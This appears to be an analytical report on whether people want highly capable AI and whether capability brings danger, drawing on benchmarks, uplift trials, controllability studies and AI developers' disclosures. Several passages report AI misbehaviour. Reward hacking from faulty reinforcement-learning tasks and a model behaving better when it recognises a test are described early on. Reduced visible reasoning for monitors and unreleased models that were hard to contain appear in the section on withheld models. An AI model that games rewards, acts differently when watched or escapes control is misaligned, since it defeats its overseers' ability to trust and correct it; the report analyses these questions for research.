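Even a company that reported its loss honestly might respond to a limit by pretraining a smaller model and giving it more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to maximize points at the expense of what its developers wanted. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

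As further evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining did better, but this is weak evidence. There were only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring would also improve.

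机器之心 reports that METR estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration in loss but found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A drop of 0.05 in loss therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in capability. Judging by Kaplan's figures, part of the reason is that reinforcement learning kept the index rising in 2024 and 2025 while loss barely moved, so the index had less room to speed up when pretraining began improving again.

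The acceleration could partly be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons if the figures don't correct for it. Companies also can't yet compare their losses with one another, because each uses its own data and units. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but these figures don't show which model is better.

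Loss still has advantages over the other tests. It covers many abilities at once, and it can keep falling after models have mastered the benchmarks. It is also less sensitive to elicitation, since a tester doesn't have to find the best prompt or supply the right tools. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could use it as a warning before a model is able to do much.

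Some evidence also links loss to capability when later training doesn't interfere. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models of different sizes and found that those with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. Anthropic's 2026 releases show a similar pattern even after reinforcement learning. Across Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248, 0.243 and 0.237, while scores rose from 169.9 to 174.6, 177.4 and 179.4. The later models also benefited from other improvements, so lower loss may explain only part of the rise.

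*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is probably very capable, so a developer has good reason to test it before training it further. A model with a higher loss might be weak, or it might be more capable than its loss suggests, as o3 was. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's score on a capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

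## Why does an unclear notion of capability make the two assumptions hard to test?

To test the demand assumption or the danger assumption, a researcher has to decide what capability is, rank systems by it, and then find out whether people want the more capable ones or whether those systems could do more damage. A regulator can count training operations without deciding what capability is.

### Definitions that guarantee the answer

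If a researcher defines a capable system as one that people find useful, the demand assumption is true by definition. A system that could prove theorems but that nobody wanted would count as incapable, so no product could be evidence against the assumption. The danger assumption has the same problem if "capable" means "able to have large effects on the world", because large effects include disasters.

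OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to this. It describes "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". If that were the whole definition, nobody could discover that a model with High capability added no risk. But OpenAI also gives each threshold a concrete description. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which testers can check on a practice network without deciding how much risk the model adds. Whether such models make serious attacks more likely is then a separate question, and the answer could be no.

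The two forum posts from about 2022 propose ranking systems by effectiveness. System X is more effective than system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, at least as quickly, and can do at least one thing faster. Effectiveness is close to usefulness but not identical, since people may not pay for a system that only speeds up something they never do. The demand assumption could therefore be false for effective systems, though that would be surprising.

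A fair test needs a measure of capability that doesn't depend on either outcome. Scores on a varied set of tasks are a natural candidate, but the choice of tasks can make the scores depend on an outcome too. Epoch AI looks for economically valuable benchmarks when it builds its capability index, so a correlation between the index and sales would partly reflect that selection.

Researchers can start measuring capability before they have a perfect definition of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the thermometer as an example. People began with a vague idea that some objects feel hotter than others, and noticed that mercury usually expands when it touches the hotter ones. Different observers agreed on the readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later used a theory of moving particles to explain why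 mercury expands when heated. People now trust a thermometer over their own hands, even though touch was the original standard. A measure of capability could start from experts' impressions and improve in the same way.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. This is hard to establish when no single outcome defines the property. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure academic ambition or a tendency to be anxious.

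To decide whether the scores reflect anxiety or ambition, psychologists would look at what else the scores predict. In the example, the scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relationships a "nomological network", and argue that people can't agree on whether a test is valid unless they accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence could convince one and not the other. Likewise, a high score on a mathematics exam might convince someone that an AI is "highly capable" if they mean that it reasons well, but not if they mean that it can run a company.

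Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down the nomological network before they build a benchmark. The network for reasoning would include narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and related capabilities, such as working memory. Freiesleben would start from theories of human cognition because people who hear that a model can "reason" expect roughly what they would expect of a person. The network might have to change later, since models' abilities may not be related to one another in the way people's are.

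Benchmark developers often skip even the simpler steps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts checked the 522 and reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

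| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Definition was contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Benchmark used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Developers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Developers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, which can distort the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones.

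These counts depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, including some very important ones.

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, partly fills this gap. It examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. The developers of only two of the other eight explicitly stated what they were trying to measure. Seven of the eight report the share of tasks on which the model's solution passed. Berndt and colleagues don't conclude that any of the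 benchmarks is invalid, but they point out that writing code that passes tests doesn't establish that a model can design or maintain a large system.

Combining many benchmarks can reduce the errors in each, but the combined score may still not measure capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that standard factor analysis of a public leaderboard produces a dominant factor that seems mostly to track the models' size. Someone who used that factor to test the danger assumption might only be comparing large models with small ones. Kearns proposes a method that separates size from capability, and it predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws.

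Poor construct validity makes any result ambiguous. If buyers won't pay more for models with higher scores, they may not want more capability, or the scores may not measure it.

### A moving baseline

The next problem is what to compare a system with. The forum posts use the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That year, someone with AlexNet could sort a huge collection of photographs more accurately than someone without it. Today the same program's effectiveness has fallen to nothing, because much better tools are free and it no longer gives its owner an advantage.

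The posts address this by attaching a year to the measure. A system's 2020-effectiveness is how much it adds to what a person could do with the technology available in 2020. For example, suppose a job takes 10 hours with 2020 tools, 2 hours with the best free tools of 2026, and 1 hour 50 minutes with a new product. The product saves over eight hours compared with the 2020 tools, but ten minutes compared with the 2026 tools.

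Buyers care about the ten-minute difference from the free tools, since they can have those tools anyway. Questions about demand therefore need the current year as the baseline. A fixed year is better for questions about danger, because it captures the total gain even when each new model adds only a little.

Besides its 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. Taking existing systems into account may be a sensible way to judge one more release, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the technology had become since 2021. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules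 after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being revised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it in September, when Astra became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

Fixing the year has drawbacks. Testers can take away people's tools, but one of the posts points out that they can't make people forget a scientific discovery that an AI system has made and everyone has learned about. Defences also improve. A program that could have broken into most company networks in 2020 might fail against the software those companies use now. A danger test should therefore fix the year for the attacker's other tools, but use current defences.

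### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

To find out whether an AI system could help kill a large number of people, researchers cannot let it try, so they have to infer the answer from safer tasks. The more guarded of the two forum posts gives the example of a person and an AI system that together succeed at 100 harmless tasks, such as planning events, publishing mathematical research and playing games. It is unclear whether anyone could predict from this that the pair could also gain a large amount of political influence or commit mass murder, because there would be no earlier cases to check the prediction against.

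This kind of inference can be sound. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists talk about the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways. They can do this because a well-supported theory connects the measurements. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's skill at one task produces skill at another.

Researchers can still look for evidence that their predictions work. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging AI agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between rankings on the tested tasks and rankings on tasks outside the test. Researchers could apply the same idea to danger by predicting how models will do on harmless tasks that increasingly resemble the dangerous one, and checking each prediction. Successful predictions would make the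 final one, about the dangerous task itself, more credible. The evidence would be most convincing if the harmless tasks shared the features that make the dangerous one hard, such as an opponent who fights back or the need to avoid being noticed.

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, but a model could do well on questions about each stage and still be unable to complete the whole process. The company also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

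The more guarded post also argues that if performance doesn't generalise at all, AI is unlikely to pose unexpected dangers, because a system that got better at mathematics wouldn't also get better at anything harmful. The post adds that today's systems could be specialised and future ones general, so a finding about current systems might not apply to later ones. The correlations between benchmarks suggest that performance already generalises to some extent.

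The argument is right about surprises, but it doesn't rule out danger, since a developer could still deliberately build a system for one harmful task. The most worrying possibility may be that performance generalises to some tasks and not others, in a pattern nobody can predict. Dangerous skills could then appear unexpectedly, and tests on harmless tasks would be a poor guide to when they will appear.

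### A test of the demand assumption

A researcher could test demand by offering similar companies several versions of an AI system and recording how much they will pay to keep using it after three months. The versions should vary separately in capability and in how easily people can direct them. Price, speed, brand and customer support should stay the same, and companies should be free to use any other tools on the market. The researcher should measure capability with tasks that were not chosen for their commercial value.

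If companies wouldn't pay more for the more capable versions, even when these were easy to direct, that would count against the demand assumption. It would also count against the assumption if companies paid more for capability at first but stopped paying more at a level of capability well below the researcher's standard for "highly capable". If companies paid more for capability only when they could direct it, that would support demand for effectiveness instead. Existing uplift trials provide some of this evidence, because they measure how much AI adds to people's work.

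Capability and ease of direction would be difficult to vary independently, because training a model to follow instructions can also change its test scores. The trial would also provide little evidence about developers, who might spend heavily on more capable systems because they expect future customers to want them. A separate study would have to look at what developers spend and why.

### A test of the danger assumption

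To test the assumption about danger, the researcher could give similarly skilled teams AI systems that vary widely in capability, and ask them to complete harmless versions of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network or carrying out a laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe. A comparison group would use only tools from the base year. The researcher would also run the AI systems without human users, since the danger might come from the systems themselves.

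All the teams should have the same time, money and training, and face the same defences. Testers should remove the systems' refusals and put equal effort into eliciting what each system can do. Otherwise a more capable system might look safer just because it refused more often. Testers should record the most damaging thing each team or system managed to do, because the danger assumption is about the worst a system can do, not its average behaviour.

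Counting real accidents would be easier but less informative. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. Companies can count crashes and the times automated driving disengages, but a lower count doesn't show that a car is safer unless someone has established how the count relates to safety. Similarly, a dangerous AI system could have caused no accidents because its users were careful.

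The danger assumption would lose support if more capable systems did no better than less capable ones on tasks that stand in for several kinds of harm. Evidence on dangerous abilities already exists for some of these harms. A single result showing no difference wouldn't be enough, because the task might be a poor stand-in. The researcher should decide before the trial which score counts as "highly capable". Otherwise, a supporter of the assumption could dismiss every negative result by saying that the systems weren't capable enough yet. Cronbach and Meehl argue that someone whose predictions keep failing can't go on claiming that a test measures a construct, because the failures show that the construct is too loosely defined to test.

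## Do people want highly capable AI, or AI they can direct?

The demand assumption is only about capability, but people buy AI to achieve their own goals. The two forum posts from about 2022 therefore argue that developers compete on effectiveness, not just intelligence.

### Effectiveness

The posts define system X as at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y, in the same time or less. This standard is demanding because X fails it if it is slower for even one task, including one that hardly anyone cares about. Suppose an accountant can prepare a tax return in one hour and check a contract in three with X, but needs two hours for each with Y. Neither system is at least as effective as the other, so ranking them means deciding how much each task matters, as with benchmark scores.

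The ranking can also depend on the user. A specialist might achieve a lot with a system that a layperson can't use, so X could be more effective than Y for the specialist but less effective for the layperson.

### Intelligence and controllability

For cases where the AI does all the work, the posts split effectiveness into intelligence, which Legg and Hutter define as the ability to achieve goals, and controllability, which is how well a person can get the system to pursue their goals. Someone who could convey their goals perfectly would succeed as often as the system does, so any shortfall comes from imperfect control.

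Suppose system A achieves 90% of the goals it receives but understands what the user wants only 60% of the time. System B is less capable but easier to direct:

| System | Achieves the goals it receives | Understands the user's goal | Does what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

At the same price, most buyers would prefer B. A's developer couldn't change that by making A more capable, because a version that never failed at the tasks it attempted would still do what the user wanted only 60% of the time. Raising A's understanding to 74% would match B.

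Multiplying the two rates assumes that they are independent, meaning A is just as likely to succeed at the goals it understands as at the ones it misunderstands. In practice, goals that are hard to explain may also be hard to achieve. If all of A's failures fell on goals it had misunderstood, it would deliver 60%. If they all fell on goals it had understood, it would deliver 50%. The same reasoning gives B between 65% and 70%, so B does better than A either way, but the overlap could decide which system does better if their rates were closer.

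In the calculation, the user also gets only one chance to explain. Easy corrections favour the more capable system. If the user can spot a misunderstanding and try again, with a fresh 60% chance that A understands, A will understand 84% of goals within two tries and deliver about 76%, while B will rise only to about 70%.

Some failures are also worse than others. A misunderstands the user and then successfully does the wrong thing 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), compared with 3.5% for B. This is a nuisance if the task is drawing a logo, but it could be ruinous if the task is moving money between accounts.

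Buyers in this example still want capability. Raising B's success rate from 70% to 80% would add 9.5 points, while raising A's from 90% to 100% would add only 6. Extra capability is worth more to people who can direct it, so better control should increase demand for capability.

Some people in online discussions of AI safety would reject the distinction between highly capable AI and AI that people can direct. They argue that capability means doing what people actually want, so a driverless car that reaches its destination by running stop signs is less capable than one that obeys them. But this meaning of capability makes the assumption that people want highly capable AI almost true by definition.

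The split fails when the person does part of the work. If a lawyer corrects an AI system's draft, the result depends on how good the draft was, how easy it is to check, and how well the lawyer spots mistakes. One could treat the lawyer and the system as a single unit and ask how well it achieves a client's goals. But measuring the unit's intelligence would require knowing its own goal, which is unclear if the lawyer and the system are pursuing slightly different goals.

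### What a model can produce and what users can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured something close to controllability in models that generate pictures and text. They divide a user's loss into two parts:

best possible result − result the user gets = producibility gap + steerability gap

The producibility gap is the difference between the best possible result and the best the model could produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best the model could produce and what the user gets. Suppose a perfect picture would be worth 10 to a user, the model's best picture 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so widening the range of pictures the model can produce would recover at most one of the five lost points.

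To measure steerability alone, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate a picture and then asked people to recreate it by prompting the same model. The model had already produced the picture, so a failure couldn't mean that it was incapable of doing so. The study had 277 people try to recreate 554 pictures from 10 image models, with five attempts at each.

Other people then rated the results and said they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. Trying again hardly helped. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Much of the improvement seems to have been luck, since a language model that rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target achieved 52% of the improvement that people did with the same number of attempts. If other systems behave like this, the second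 explanation in system A's favor may not help its case much.

Bad prompts were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model produced from it.

A smaller study used five language models, including GPT-4o. People tried to get a model to write a particular headline without using the words that appeared only in that headline, and raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results.

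Both tasks are harder than most ordinary uses, because someone who needs a picture for a presentation would usually accept many different ones. The models are also old. The study's more lasting finding is that steerability and producibility can change separately. When Vafa and colleagues limited the random variation in one model's pictures, people found it easier to steer, but it could produce fewer different pictures. DALL-E 3 was more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 and no harder to steer.

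A better interface can also make a product more effective without making the underlying model more capable. In another experiment, with 500 people, some users chose among variations of a picture instead of rewriting their prompts. When a reinforcement-learning method set how much the variations differed, pictures improved more than twice as much on average as they did with rewritten prompts.

### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

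Uplift trials measure effectiveness more directly, by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. The best-known trial of programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

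| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI, although the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The posts' definition concerns what people *can* do, and the developers were free to ignore the tools, so by that definition having AI couldn't have made them less effective. They used the tools because they mistakenly thought they were saving time, and someone in that position might happily pay for a tool that slows them down.

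The average leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and finds that they support a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which quantity one estimates. AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is so wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because AI tools have improved so much. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

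METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for only three of them. The true saving is 15%, but a developer who submits only the other seven will appear to save nothing. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 20% instead of about 6%, but it uses assumptions chosen to lean towards large effects.

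The selection problem makes uplift harder to measure, but it is also evidence of demand. Some developers turned down $50 an hour because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay probably explains part of this, since the first trial paid $150. The refusals are also evidence only of what developers believed AI would do for them, and developers in the first trial were wrong about that.

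### Do better models help people more?

Testing the demand assumption requires comparing more capable systems with less capable ones, whereas METR's trials compare AI with no AI. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. Their tasks, such as analysing an experiment or evaluating a contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experts graded it at least 5 out of 7.

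Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and basic earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of model progress also cut the time per task by about 8%. This is fairly direct evidence that users benefit from more capable models. The effect of training compute alone is much less certain. A tenfold increase was associated with about 6% less time per task, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance.

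More capable models didn't improve the quality of people's work, however. For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also graded answers that the models produced by themselves:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with AI, whichever model they had | about 4.35 |

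People improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse, even though a grade of 5 doubled their pay. Many people with the strongest models would probably have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. In this case, the model's own ability didn't predict what a person could achieve with it.

If these results are typical, an employer who has staff rework everything would get faster work from a stronger model, but not better work. An employer who lets the model work alone would get both. Demand for highly capable AI may therefore depend on how willing people are to let it work unsupervised, and they are unlikely to allow that if they can't direct it.

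More capable models sometimes improve the quality of people's work. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute made people 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. The models in the 2025 trial also had very few of the tools that AI agents now use, so its results may understate what people can achieve with current agents.

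A more recent trial tested a current product, but only against working without AI. Stewart, Anise and colleagues at the design software company Figma recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app (*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, 2026). Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written instructions. Among the people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time.

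Most of this gain came from the product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving wasn't statistically significant. Figma was testing its own product, and counting only the people who finished could distort the result. Still, the difference between the two groups shows that a system's effectiveness depends on who uses it.

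The time people spend checking a model's work also limits how much a better model can help. Lijo examines GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and calculates that if a person reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. This implies that reviewing a task takes about 28% as long as doing it by hand. Even a model that worked instantly and never made a mistake would hit that limit, unless its work was quicker to check or people stopped checking it.

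Lijo also argues that any time AI saves has to be weighed against the extra errors it lets through. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes per job but lets through one more error in every 20 jobs. It then saves 10 hours for each extra error, so it's worth using only if an error takes less than 10 hours to fix.

### Adoption and spending

Stewart and colleagues cite 2026 surveys in which 79% of corporate organisations had adopted generative AI to some degree and 91% of designers used AI at least weekly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, quotes Google's Sundar Pichai as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. In late 2024, the figure was just over a quarter. Each week at Stripe, a payments company, agents complete more than 1,300 code changes that contain no human-written code.

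Workers also say they would give up a lot of money to keep their AI tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month, and believed that it made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. One explanation is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard.

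METR considers the salary figure weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries, and employers get much of the benefit when their staff become more productive. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who would have known about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

AI developers put enormous resources into making models more capable. Merali estimates that training compute for leading models grew about ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2025. This supports the claim that people, or at least developers, will devote a lot of time and money to getting highly capable AI.

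These figures show demand for AI that people expect to be useful, which isn't quite the same as demand for capability. Customers may buy a new model for its capability, price, speed or ease of use, and sales figures don't separate these reasons. Some people who use AI didn't choose to. Shopify, for example, told all its staff to use it, and its teams must show that AI can't do a job before asking to hire someone.

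Expectations can also be wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. *Vibe Coding* describes data from May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still more productive with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than productivity. A company that counted only the extra code could easily overestimate how much it was benefiting from AI.

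This may not matter much in the short run for forecasting what developers will build. If investors and customers expect more capable models to be more useful, they will pay for those models even if that expectation is wrong. Repeated disappointment would eventually reduce demand, but that could take years.

### Models that companies have built but not released

Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the companies, many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new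 models.

The sources are anonymous, so the report is better evidence of what employees believe than of how the models behave. But the companies' replies were hardly reassuring. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

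One interpretation is that poor control limits demand. A company can't earn much from a model it can't safely release, however capable the model is, so it has a strong incentive to improve control first. OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits this. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

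However, customers may still want a model that a company withholds. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Plenty of customers would probably pay for that model, including some who wouldn't worry much about its risks to other people. Poor control is therefore limiting what companies supply, and the reports don't show how much customers would want the withheld models if they could buy them.

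The other interpretation is that developers will build models they can't fully control, then use them internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a stage between research and external deployment, with its own testing and monitoring.

Anthropic has kept at least one stronger model for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review of a document the company published in August 2026, describes one called Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's other models on Anthropic's capability index, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

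Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal because it was specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The decision would be evidence that poor control keeps capable models off the market only if danger was the reason.

Internal use could be valuable enough to justify building a model that the company never sells. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what this means for research:

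researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code raises their total output by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. AI may also write longer code than people do for the same purpose. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, the adjusted increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and output roughly doubles. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's coding agents, so it doesn't show how much a withheld model adds. But a company that expected even a modest further gain could have good reason to train a model for its own use.

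The internal-use interpretation better explains what companies have built, while the control interpretation helps explain what they have released. If developers count among the people who want highly capable AI, the demand assumption can be true even if customers never get to use the strongest models. However, developers may have expected to control these models when they began training them. A clearer test would be whether they train more powerful models after finding that they can't control the ones they have. Staff at both companies are debating this, and Mills reports that Anthropic has already delayed pretraining one recent model to allow more time for security.

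These models can be hard to control and still usually do what their users ask. A model that produces a proof when a mathematician asks for one is controllable in the sense that matters to most buyers. But the more guarded of the two forum posts points out that a system can be controllable most of the time and still fail catastrophically. If a model does what its users want in 99.99% of tasks, most users will be very satisfied, but it will still fail 100 times in a million tasks. Buyers have a strong incentive to demand a model that usually obeys them, but less incentive to pay to prevent rare disasters, especially when other people would suffer most of the harm.

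Companies may also find ways to sell the benefits of a model without releasing it. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would pay for useful results, and their money could fund models they never direct.

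## Does more capability bring more power to destroy?

The danger assumption combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| A more capable system... | Evidence |
|---|---|
| could do more harm if someone misused it | Trials of what people achieve with and without it, and tests of dangerous skills with the safeguards off |
| would do more harm if its own goals were bad | Tests of what it can do unaided, and of whether it makes the same mistakes consistently |
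| will in fact do more harm | Real incidents, how often it misbehaves, and what access and defences exist |

The word "can" limits the assumption to the claims about misuse and bad goals. The claim about actual harm is stronger because harm also depends on opportunity. A very dangerous system might never get the chance to do anything, while a much weaker one might control a hospital's drug supply.

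### Hacking

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a weakness in the software, called a vulnerability, and then develop a way to use it, called an exploit. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large improvement in both skills and gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capability index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

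An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead in hacking and level with GPT-5.5. Epoch has a convincing explanation for the difference. Some of the early tests used an unfinished version of the model, and many of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, which the earlier analysis treated as its strongest evidence, the models scored 83.1% and 81.8%, but Epoch suspects there was little room to score higher. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a large gap.

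The same analysis estimated that Mythos Preview was only one or two months ahead of the trend in general capability. If this estimate and Epoch's are both about right, the model's hacking ability was well ahead of its other abilities. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks (82.7% to 82%), but was much worse at developing exploits. Two models can therefore have similar general capability but differ a lot in how useful they would be to a criminal.

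Over a longer period, models' hacking skills have clearly improved along with their general capability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. CyScenarioBench requires models to complete whole attacks on simulated systems. Gemini 3 Pro, which led Epoch's general index in December 2025, completed none of them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

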